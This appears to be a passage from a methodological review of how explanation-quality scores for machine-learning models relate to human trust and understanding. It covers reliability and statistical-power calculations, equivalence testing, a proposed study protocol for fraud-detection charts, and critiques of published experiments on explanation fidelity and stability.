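Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. A fidelity score may be unreliable because the explainer gives different results on each run, or because the program tests only a sample of feature sets. If the score's reliability is 0.7 and the ratings' reliability is 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as about 0.26 (0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.4)). The study then needs about 110 explanations instead of 29 to detect it.

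Researchers estimate the reliability of ratings with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose 10% of the variation in confidence comes from differences between charts, 30% from analysts who give generally higher or lower ratings, and 60% from everything else. The ICC for a single rating is 0.10. If it only matters whether analysts put the charts in the same order, the 30% is excluded and the ICC is 10/70, or 0.14. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, along with a simpler one that doesn't separate out the raters. If the version based on order is clearly higher, some raters consistently give higher ratings than others.

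Averaging over several analysts raises the reliability:

reliability of an average of k ratings = k × ICC / [ 1 + (k − 1) × ICC ]

With a single-rating ICC of 0.10, an average of six ratings has a reliability of 0.40 and an average of 24 has 0.73. But spreading ratings over more charts uses analysts' time more efficiently than collecting more ratings per chart, provided each chart gets enough ratings to estimate the ICC. In the example above, the study needs 110 charts with six ratings each, or 660 ratings in total. With 24 ratings per chart, it needs only about 60 charts but 1,440 ratings.

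Studies should report the ICC as a number, because verbal labels for it are unhelpful. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* and *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* cite the same guideline for different bands, so 0.45 counts as "fair" in one and "poor" in the other. Liedeker and colleagues describe agreement between their raters as low for single ratings and modest for averages, but without the values, readers cannot calculate how much attenuation to expect.

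If each analyst rates only some of the charts, plain averages will also be too low for charts that happened to get strict raters. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking each item's value from an ordinal mixed-effects model, which adjusts for differences in raters' strictness.

A researcher can correct an observed correlation for measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it doesn't make up for a sample that was too small. Someone who plans to choose charts by their scores should correct only for error in the ratings, because the scores they use will still contain error.

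### The range of scores and the look of the chart

A correlation also shrinks if the charts in the study differ little on the score. If the study's scores have u times the standard deviation of those in the wider set of charts, the expected correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the quality scores have half their usual spread, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28. This can easily happen when all the charts come from variants of SHAP, or when a very confident model gives every chart nearly the same deletion score. If a researcher adds deliberately bad charts and doubles the spread, the correlation rises to 0.76, although the score is no better at ranking the charts that a bank might use. Some of the artificial systems that Schuff and colleagues tested gave random answers or random supporting facts. Researchers who mix real and artificial cases should report the correlation with and without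 the artificial ones.

Visual complexity is the most likely confounder, since a simple chart, like a sharp heat map, may both score better and look more convincing. Suppose fidelity correlates with confidence at 0.4, and visual complexity correlates with each of them at −0.6. Adjusting for complexity gives

[0.4 − (−0.6)(−0.6)] / [(1 − 0.36)^½ × (1 − 0.36)^½] = 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 0.06

so almost nothing remains. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, note that controlling for a variable can also strengthen or reverse an association.

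To find out whether fidelity itself affects analysts, a researcher should adjust for chart complexity or, better, give every chart the same number of bars and the same layout. A developer who only wants a substitute for a user study can skip the adjustment, but should check that the fidelity score predicts analysts' responses better than a simple count of the bars. Schuff and colleagues included two such measures in their comparison, the number of supporting sentences and the number of words.

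### Many scores and new data

The study by Liedeker and colleagues had seven scores, six ratings and three datasets, which give 126 correlations. If no score were related to any rating, about six of these correlations would still be significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive. The researcher compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction requires a larger sample: detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 explanations for a single test, but about 200 at the strictest Holm threshold for 126 tests. It is therefore best to name one or two scores in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

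Predicting ratings that played no part in fitting the model is a stricter test. In cross-validation, the researcher fits the model on part of the data, predicts the remainder, and repeats this until every case has been predicted once. The result is

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

If a score's correlation with confidence is 0.3, a straight-line fit can explain at most 9% of the variation in confidence. A negative R² means that the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average. The researcher should hold out all the charts for a payment together, because a model trained on some of them could learn how analysts react to that payment and appear to predict the rest. To claim that a score will work for new explainers, she should also hold out whole explainers.

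A negative R² can result from having too many scores for the number of charts, so it doesn't prove that the scores are useless. A linear regression that uses seven scores and only 24 charts will fit chance patterns and do badly on new charts. If the seven scores were normally distributed and unrelated to the ratings, R² on new charts would average roughly −0.5.

### Telling no effect from too little data

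A non-significant correlation may mean that there is no relationship or that the study was too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and then test whether the data rule it out.

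Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard procedure, in which the researcher tests the result against an upper and a lower bound. For a correlation, each test statistic is

Z = [ z(r) − z(bound) ] × √(n − 3)

where z is Fisher's transformation. The researcher can claim equivalence if Z is below −1.645 for the upper bound and above 1.645 for the lower. (The inequalities printed in Lakens's section on correlations are the wrong way round.) This gives the same answer as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

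Suppose a score must have a correlation of at least 0.3 with confidence to be useful, and the observed correlation is 0.10, which isn't significantly different from zero with either 40 or 200 charts. With 40 charts, the 90% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.35, so a useful correlation is still possible. With 200 charts, it runs from −0.02 to 0.21, which rules one out. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* warns that the error rates of this equivalence test are unreliable when the sample is small and the bounds are narrow.

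A non-inferiority test uses one bound to show that something is not meaningfully worse than an alternative. For example, a bank wants to replace its explainer with a faster one and will accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points in analysts' accuracy. If accuracy is 70% with both and each is used for 840 independent decisions, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±3.7 points, so the new explainer passes. With 200 decisions each, the interval is about ±7.5 points, which is too wide for the bank to tell whether the loss is within its limit.

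It makes more sense to set the bound by considering what a correlation of that size would let a developer do. For normally distributed data, a score that correlates with confidence at 0.3 identifies which of two charts gives more confidence about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.5, it is right 67% of the time. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a bound use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a poor choice here, because researchers running a very small study could then declare a score useless after ruling out only very large correlations.

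### A protocol for one fidelity and one stability score

The following plan uses fraud charts to test whether infidelity and the local Lipschitz score each predict analysts' responses well enough to help choose between explainers. Both scores are reversed so that higher is better.

1. Before collecting data, publish the formulas, the baseline for absent features, the two main tests and the thresholds below.
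2. Run a pilot to estimate the reliability of the scores and ratings, specifically for differences between two charts of the same payment. The numbers below assume 0.7 for the scores and 0.4 for an average of six ratings.
3. Choose 140 payments, half of which the model gets wrong. For each, draw two explainers at random from a set of at least six and produce a chart from each, with four bars and the same layout.
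4. Give each of 42 analysts 40 payments, so that each of the 280 charts gets six ratings and nobody sees the same payment twice. After each decision, the analyst rates her confidence in it on six levels from 50% to 100%, and then estimates how likely the model is to be right. Nobody learns the outcomes until the study is over.
5. To test infidelity, reverse the estimates for payments the model got wrong, so that a high number always means well-placed trust. Since half the outputs are wrong, a chart that raises trust equally on every payment gains nothing. Then correlate the score with these estimates within payments, using Bakdash and Marusich's method with payments in the place of participants. Analyse decision confidence with the ordinal model as a secondary result.
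6. To test the Lipschitz score, hold another session with 140 pairs of nearly identical payments that have the same risk score. The analyst sees both payments with charts from one explainer and rates how reliable the system seems. Again, use two explainers per pair and six ratings for each. Compute the score in the usual way, from altered copies of one of the payments, and correlate it with the ratings within pairs.

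The smallest useful correlation between a score and analysts' average response is set at 0.35. A score with that correlation would identify the better of two charts about 61% of the time. With a rating reliability of 0.4, the correlation would appear in the data as 0.22. This design has about 80% power to detect an observed correlation of 0.26 with Holm's correction for two tests, so its power to detect 0.22 is lower.

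| Significantly above zero? | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reaches 0.22 | The score passes |
| Yes | Entirely below 0.22 | It fails, because the relationship is too weak to use |
| No | Entirely below 0.22 | It fails, because the data rule out a useful relationship |
| No | Reaches 0.22 | Undecided, and the study needs more payments |

If a score has no relationship with the responses at all, the study has about an 84% chance of ruling out a useful one.

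The infidelity score should also fail the test if analysts trust the model's wrong outputs more when the chart has a better score, even if the overall correlation is positive. Both scores must improve predictions of analysts' responses to held-out payments and explainers, compared with a model that uses only visual features, such as how unequal the bars are. The Lipschitz score needs another check to catch charts that never change. The researcher can add pairs of payments that have the same risk score for different reasons, using a model simple enough for those reasons to be known. If analysts find the system more reliable when its charts stay the same for these pairs too, they are rewarding sameness, and the bank shouldn't use the Lipschitz score to choose an explainer.

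## Experiments that change fidelity or stability on purpose

A fidelity score can correlate with confidence because of something else about the charts, such as how crowded they look. An experiment can rule this out. The researcher makes a more faithful and a less faithful version of each chart, then randomly assigns each analyst to see one or the other. If one group is more confident in its decisions than chance would explain, the difference between the versions caused it.

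Researchers can also construct explanations whose fidelity they know in advance. The experiment then tests how people respond to fidelity itself, regardless of how well any formula measures it.

This reasoning only works if the versions differ in nothing else that people react to. Keeping the model constant is fairly easy. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) pairs heat maps of varying quality with predictions from the same strong model. The explanation's appearance is harder to control, because an explanation that misrepresents the model often looks odd.

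### Trust in faithful and unfaithful explanations

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an early experiment in which participants played the administrator of a company's social media page and marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then marked the same 15 tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's prediction beside each.

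Some participants also saw four words highlighted in colour in each tweet. In the faithful version, these were the decisive words according to an explanation method or the classifier's own weights. In the random version, a program picked four words at random. The researchers combined faithful, random and no highlights with three classifiers, which were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. The last was a copy of the best classifier, trained on reversed labels. Each of the 286 participants with valid answers saw one of the nine combinations, so each group had about 32 people.

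To check the highlights, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same label as before on at least 97% of tweets with faithful highlights, and on 72% to 77% with random ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the random highlights still carried some information about the model.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust (1 to 5) | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice |
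|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% | 27% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% | 33% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% | 17% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% | 25% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% | 33% |

Self-reported trust depended mostly on accuracy. Fidelity mattered only for the 76% classifier, where random highlights lowered trust by 0.4 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. For the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlights lowered trust by the same amount. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people noticed the 76% classifier's three or four mistakes and looked to the highlights for an explanation. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also corrected their significance tests for nine comparisons, but nine groups form 36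 pairs, so the borderline results deserve some caution.

The last two columns of the table correspond to one minus RSR and to RAIR. With the 97% classifier, faithful highlights made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict, but these people reported no more trust than those who saw random highlights. This classifier made only about one mistake per set of tweets, so the difference between 36% and 6% comes from roughly one decision per person. With the 76% classifier, which gave people more chances to accept a wrong verdict, the three groups hardly differed. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

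Random highlights can also fall on words like "the" and "with", while faithful ones in an offensive tweet probably fall on the insult. People could therefore have lost trust at 76% because the highlights looked meaningless rather than because fidelity was low. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would also accept an explanation that looked meaningful but didn't reflect the model.

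In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues edited LIME and SHAP charts by hand instead of drawing features at random. Thirty people predicted school students' grades from ten facts about each student, such as study time and absences. The researchers treated permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when one feature's values are shuffled, as the truth about the model. They adjusted some charts to match it, distorted the important features in others, and showed no chart for some students.

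After each task, participants rated five statements, such as "The ML explanation system is trustworthy." Average ratings did not differ significantly between faithful charts, distorted charts and no chart, whether the charts came from LIME or SHAP.

Wang and colleagues also report "behaviour-based trust", which they define as the share of appropriate decisions. This is closer to accuracy than to trust, because a participant who distrusted a chart, ignored it and predicted the right grade would score as trusting it. By this measure, people did better with either kind of chart than with none, but their scores did not differ significantly between faithful and distorted charts.

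That null result is weak evidence that fidelity doesn't matter. Each person saw each condition only twice. The main analysis also treated the three conditions as separate groups of people, although the same 30 people took part in all of them. With separate groups of 30, two conditions have to differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The paper also describes participants as basing their predictions on both the true feature importance and the charts. If they could see the true values, a distorted chart had little chance of misleading them.

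Using permutation importance as the standard of truth is also a problem because it describes a model's behaviour across all students, while LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. If absences matter little to the model in general but decided one student's predicted grade, a faithful chart for that student should show a long bar for absences, and editing it to match the general ranking would make it less faithful.

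Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, found that trust rose with fidelity. They asked 57 psychology students to learn how an AI sorted wines into two regions from seven measurements. Three groups had a decision tree that imitated the AI, with one, two or three levels of questions, and a fourth group had no tree. A deeper tree can imitate the AI more closely. Both trust in the AI (p = .020) and the students' ratings of how well they understood it rose with depth.

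But a deeper tree is also longer and more detailed, so students may have trusted it because it looked thorough. Their accuracy was very similar at all three depths, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect. Students with the deepest tree took about three times as long per decision as those with the shallowest.

Students who saw no tree generally trusted the AI more than those who saw one or two levels. Similarly, participants in Papenmeier and colleagues' study trusted the 97% classifier most when it came without highlights. In both cases, participants had good reason to think the system was accurate, either from its answers or because the researchers had told them it was nearly perfect. When people already have such reasons, an explanation may have more room to lower their trust than to raise it.

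### Explanations that match the outputs but hide the reasons

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) changed which features the explanation mentioned while keeping a fidelity score almost constant. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so some participants could see the model itself.

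Other participants each saw one of three different sets of rules that imitated the model. In all, 41 of the students took part in this stage, and each said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
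| The model's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Imitation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each version had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance can't easily explain a difference between about one in ten and about eight in ten. Most of the students' written reasons also concerned race and gender.

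Agreement with the model's outputs measures fidelity only in the narrow sense. Students trusted the model more when shown the two imitations that left out features driving its outputs. Those imitations were unfaithful by the broad definition. All four explanations had nearly equal agreement scores, so a researcher who relied on those scores could not have explained the difference in trust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with a model on every case and still name the wrong feature. Suppose two features always have the same value. If the model answers "yes" when the second is at least zero, an explanation that says it answers "yes" when the first is at least zero will always match its answers. In real data, a combination of other facts can often stand in for race, so an explanation can omit race even though the model uses it. Rudin gives the reverse example, in which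 the explanation names race although the model never used it.

The problem persisted even though the researchers told every participant beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Letting people ask questions may work better. Six other students used a tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that asking questions helps, but the result is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model among those who saw its own rules.

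The students judged a whole model once and made no bail decisions, so the experiment did not measure confidence on single cases. It did show that people can trust an explanation that looks sensible but misrepresents the model, a question Papenmeier and colleagues left open. The students trusted such an explanation far more than an accurate one.

### Wrong explanations for right advice

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether incorrect explanations also lead to worse decisions. Their 136 participants identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. Depending on the group, the explanation was a written description or a set of example images. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations. In an example from a related paper, *Imperfect Natural Language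 Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues pair a correct suggestion, cerulean warbler, with a description that wrongly gives the bird a white belly and a grey head.

Baer and colleagues, who review this work, report that incorrect explanations lowered participants' accuracy, particularly among people who were not bird experts. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people need knowledge of the task to judge an explanation. An expert can see that the description doesn't fit a warbler and rely on the photograph instead.

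In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to architectural styles and added a later test without the AI's help. Incorrect text explanations made the 160 participants less accurate at classifying buildings, both with the AI and later on their own. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, and it occurred even when the AI's advice was right.

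Baer and colleagues caution that the results of experiments on joint accuracy may reflect changes in trust or reliance instead of understanding. Such changes are less likely to fully explain Spitzer's result, because participants no longer had any advice to rely on in the later test. They may have learned false rules about architecture, or the bad explanations may have made them ignore the AI's correct answers and so learn less from them.

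Morrison and colleagues call an explanation incorrect when it doesn't fit the AI's prediction. This differs from low fidelity, because a description can fit the bird without reflecting what the model used to identify it. Experiments of this kind show that false statements about the subject harm people's decisions, but not what happens when an explanation is wrong only about the model.

### Fidelity lowered in steps

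Baer and colleagues designed a task in which participants could not use knowledge of the subject. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each 200 time points long. To make each curve, they generated random ups and downs, then added a peak or a valley 30 points long at a random place. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The random movements produced bumps of similar size, so participants could not easily tell which one mattered without help.

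A heat map marked a stretch of the curve as important but did not show whether the added feature was a peak or a valley, so participants also had to read the curve under the colour. For one group, the researchers centred the map on the added feature. For the other three, they moved it left or right at random so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature and extended over an irrelevant part of the curve. All the maps had the same colours, smoothness and amount of noise.

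Participants practised on 20 curves, predicting the AI's answer and then seeing it. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. In this forward simulation test, someone who guesses will be right on half the curves.

| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
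| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The researchers had planned five comparisons. They set .10, or two more errors in 20 predictions, as the smallest accuracy loss that would matter, and used a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a loss that large.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Baer and colleagues' reading |
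|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No meaningful difference |

This is good evidence that a large loss of fidelity reduces understanding, since people were randomly assigned to the groups and only the position of the map differed. But "meaningful reduction" is a generous label for the step from 85% to 70%. It means that accuracy fell significantly and that the data could not rule out a loss of .10. The estimated loss was smaller than .10.

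The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but it may be the most important one in practice because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much. They planned for a standard deviation of .173, but scores in the 100% group varied much more. If the true difference is .066, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

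Baer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation for the flat part is that average accuracy at 70% was already only .044 above guessing. It could hardly fall by another .10, so the finding of no meaningful difference between 70% and 55% was almost inevitable. The results at the higher levels fit a steady decline just as well. A straight line through the averages at 100% and 70% predicts .617 at 85%, close to the observed .625, and reaches the guessing level at about 61%. An easier task, in which people with poor maps still did clearly better than chance, would better test whether there is a threshold.

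Individual scores fell into two clusters when the maps were fully correct. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all, but the averages alone would suggest that everyone did a little worse.

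Even perfect maps were not enough for more than half of the group. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured region. They may never have realised they had to look at the curve underneath.

Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the poor maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. It also measured fidelity as overlap with a known region, and nobody knows how much overlap corresponds to a given deletion area or infidelity. A developer therefore can't use these results to decide when either score is good enough.

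### Claimed and demonstrated understanding

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations on five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although their average accuracy in predicting the AI was close to guessing. Claimed understanding fell with fidelity, but much less than the ability to predict the AI did.

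The tweet experiment gave a different result for the 76% classifier. Average perceived understanding was 3.8 out of 5 with faithful highlights and 2.9 with random ones. People can read a tweet and see that the randomly highlighted words have nothing to do with whether it is offensive. They have no such clue when a heat map on an abstract curve is slightly misplaced or a bar chart overstates one plausible fraud signal.

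In the curve experiment, ratings on the five statements correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 when the maps were fully correct. When the maps were less correct, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that the link between people's ratings and their performance may depend on the quality of the explanations.

Random error probably explains part of this pattern by weakening the correlations. Over 20 predictions, the scores of people who guess have a standard deviation of about .11. The observed values at 70% and 55% were .131 and .125, so chance accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variance in those groups' scores. A correlation of .43 in the 100% group would shrink to about .25 at 70%, even if the underlying relationship were the same.

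The 85% group is better evidence for Baer and colleagues' interpretation. Luck accounts for only about a third of the variance there, so the same relationship should have appeared as a correlation of about .38. Most of the statements showed almost no correlation. This exploratory analysis included only 51 people and needs to be replicated, but it suggests that even a modest loss of fidelity could make self-reported understanding uninformative.

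Some people also predicted well without describing the AI's rule correctly. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 curves correctly with perfect maps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the 11 who didn't describe it correctly may have learned the rule but been unable to explain it, since a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Others may have learned to use the map without understanding the AI.

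Baer and colleagues measured understanding and satisfaction, not decision confidence. Participants predicted the AI's answers but made no decisions of their own, and they weren't asked how sure they were of each prediction. Adding that question would be easy and would show whether people with misplaced maps knew they were guessing. Operators who don't know they are guessing will act on the guess when they could have asked a colleague or checked the original records.

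### Changing stability

Wang and colleagues also varied stability. Participants saw a student's details with a LIME chart, followed by two small changes to those details, each with an updated chart, and predicted the grade. The bars moved slightly after each change in the stable version and a great deal in the unstable version.

Self-reported trust again did not differ significantly. This is somewhat surprising, because participants saw the charts change. But with 30 people and two tasks per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

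The share of appropriate decisions was higher with stable charts (t = 3.84, p < .001). Wang and colleagues conclude that stability increases trust, but their measure is closer to accuracy, so the result is better evidence that stable charts helped people make the right prediction. It is also unclear whether stability caused the difference. The researchers made the stable charts by slightly varying the faithful ones. The unstable charts were less faithful, because their bars moved too much to match the true importance every time. However, distorted charts did not significantly reduce accuracy in the fidelity tasks, so the loss of fidelity may not explain the whole difference.

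Separating fidelity from stability requires explanations that are equally faithful but differ in stability. Baer and colleagues suggest applying their method of controlled levels to stability, and their curve task could be adapted for this. In their experiment, a misplaced map moved left on some curves and right on others, so the errors were also inconsistent. A new experiment could keep every map at 70% correctness. One group would always see the map too far to the left, and another would see it too far to the left or right at random.

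Both groups would get the same fidelity score, but people in the first group could learn to look slightly to the right of the coloured region. If they predicted the AI much better than the second group, some of the harm that Baer and colleagues found would come from inconsistency, not just low fidelity. To test stability in the usual sense, the researcher could also show each curve twice, slightly changed the second time, and move the map to the same side both times for one group and to opposite sides for the other. A confidence rating after each prediction would show whether people become less sure when the map jumps.

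## Studies that compare explanation methods by score and by human result

In most of the experiments above, researchers made or edited the explanations themselves, but a bank choosing an explainer needs to know about existing methods. Several teams have run two or more existing methods on the same image classifier, scored the heat maps, and given them to people. If the scores are a good guide to choosing a method, the method with the best scores should also help people most.

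### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723 of them after screening. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and a heat map for each, then predicted its output for seven new images. The new images had no heat maps, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. One comparison group trained without heat maps. Another trained with maps of what generally catches the eye in an image, which contain no information about the classifier.

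The researchers scored each method's usefulness as a ratio:

usefulness = (accuracy after training with heat maps) / (accuracy after training without them)

The usefulness score combines the ratios of accuracy with heat maps to accuracy without them from the three tests. In the first scenario, participants who trained with Grad-CAM predicted 78%, 86% and 84% of outputs correctly, compared with 56%, 66% and 63% without heat maps, which gives a usefulness of 1.34.

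In the first of three scenarios, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families, a task that is hard for non-experts. In the third, it confused kit foxes with red foxes. The classifier was wrong on half of the animal examples, so participants who just named the animal would match the classifier's answer only half the time.

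| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Bold values are significantly better than those for training without heat maps. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network and marks broad patches, while occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. The other four methods start from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

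Colin and colleagues measured fidelity as one minus the deletion area. These scores did not explain why every method failed in the fox scenario. In the other two scenarios, the least useful methods had some of the best fidelity scores. They conclude that the relationship between fidelity and usefulness is weak and possibly inverse, and that focusing on fidelity may even make explanations less useful.

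The evidence for an inverse relationship is weak, because each scenario has only six methods, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The shape of the maps could also produce such a pattern. *Making Sense of Dependence* reported that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion, which puts Grad-CAM's broad patches at a disadvantage. But a broad patch over the snow is enough for a participant to work out that the classifier is using the background.

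Colin and colleagues attribute the result for the foxes to a limit of heat maps, which show the part of an image the classifier uses but not which features of that part matter. A map that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's length, shape or colour matters. To test this explanation, they computed how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a score that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions were, the less useful the heat maps were, and similarity was high for every method on the foxes. If they are right, even a perfectly faithful map would not have helped much with the foxes. Baer and colleagues' participants faced a related difficulty when they had to read the curve under the coloured region.

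### Three kinds of evaluation, three results

Kares, Speith and colleagues added questionnaires to the comparison in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025; later version in *Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026). About 170 graduates in information and communication technology each saw heat maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three images with their maps, estimated how often the classifier was right on that class, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. They rated their trust and satisfaction at the end.

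Besides Grad-CAM, the study included LIME, which highlights whole segments of an image, and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like drawings of edges.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
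| Wrong predictions for single images | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (fidelity, high is better) | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (fidelity, low is better) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (fidelity, high is better) | 0.73 | **0.83** | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity (stability, low is better) | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Share of the map on the object (high is better) | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
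| Entropy (complexity, low is better) | 10.5 | **9.3** | 10.1 |
| Sparseness (complexity, which they read as low is better) | **0.43** | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction among Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than either of the other methods, and to better predictions for single images than LIME did. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores. Kares and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot replace user studies.

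Ranking the methods by how many scores each one leads is crude, because the result depends on which scores the researchers include. Guided Backpropagation is best on two of the three fidelity scores but is by far the least stable of the three methods, so a bank that cared mainly about stability would rank it last.

The methods rank in opposite orders on the two complexity scores, probably because the researchers read sparseness backwards. They treat a low value as meaning a concise map, but sparseness normally rises as a map concentrates on fewer pixels. With the direction reversed, Guided Backpropagation's maps are the most concise on both scores, and it leads on five of the seven scores overall. This would strengthen the main conclusion, since Grad-CAM would then come first only on insertion.

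Even so, the lack of agreement is weak evidence against any particular score. If each score ranked the three methods at random, on average Grad-CAM would come first on two or three of the seven. It came first on two, or on one after the correction.

Kares and colleagues also tested, within each method, whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. With Guided Backpropagation and LIME, people made smaller errors on classes with lower deletion areas, as expected. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, they did better on classes whose maps were less stable. The researchers suggest that less stable maps may help people judge how a map responds to small changes, but this is unlikely because participants did not see the slightly altered images used to calculate the stability score.

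A more likely problem is the analysis. Each score took only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. It therefore treated dozens of estimates for the same class as separate pieces of evidence about the maps. If participants tend to guess 75% for every class, their errors will be small wherever the classifier's true accuracy is near 75%, whatever the maps look like. With only 12 classes, these differences in error could easily correlate with one of the scores by chance. The analysis produced 12 significant results out of 21, but these are hard to interpret without a term for the class.

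### When people can solve the task themselves

Participants in both studies had to predict the classifier's output. In other comparisons, people could do well just by looking at the picture, even if they knew nothing about the classifier.

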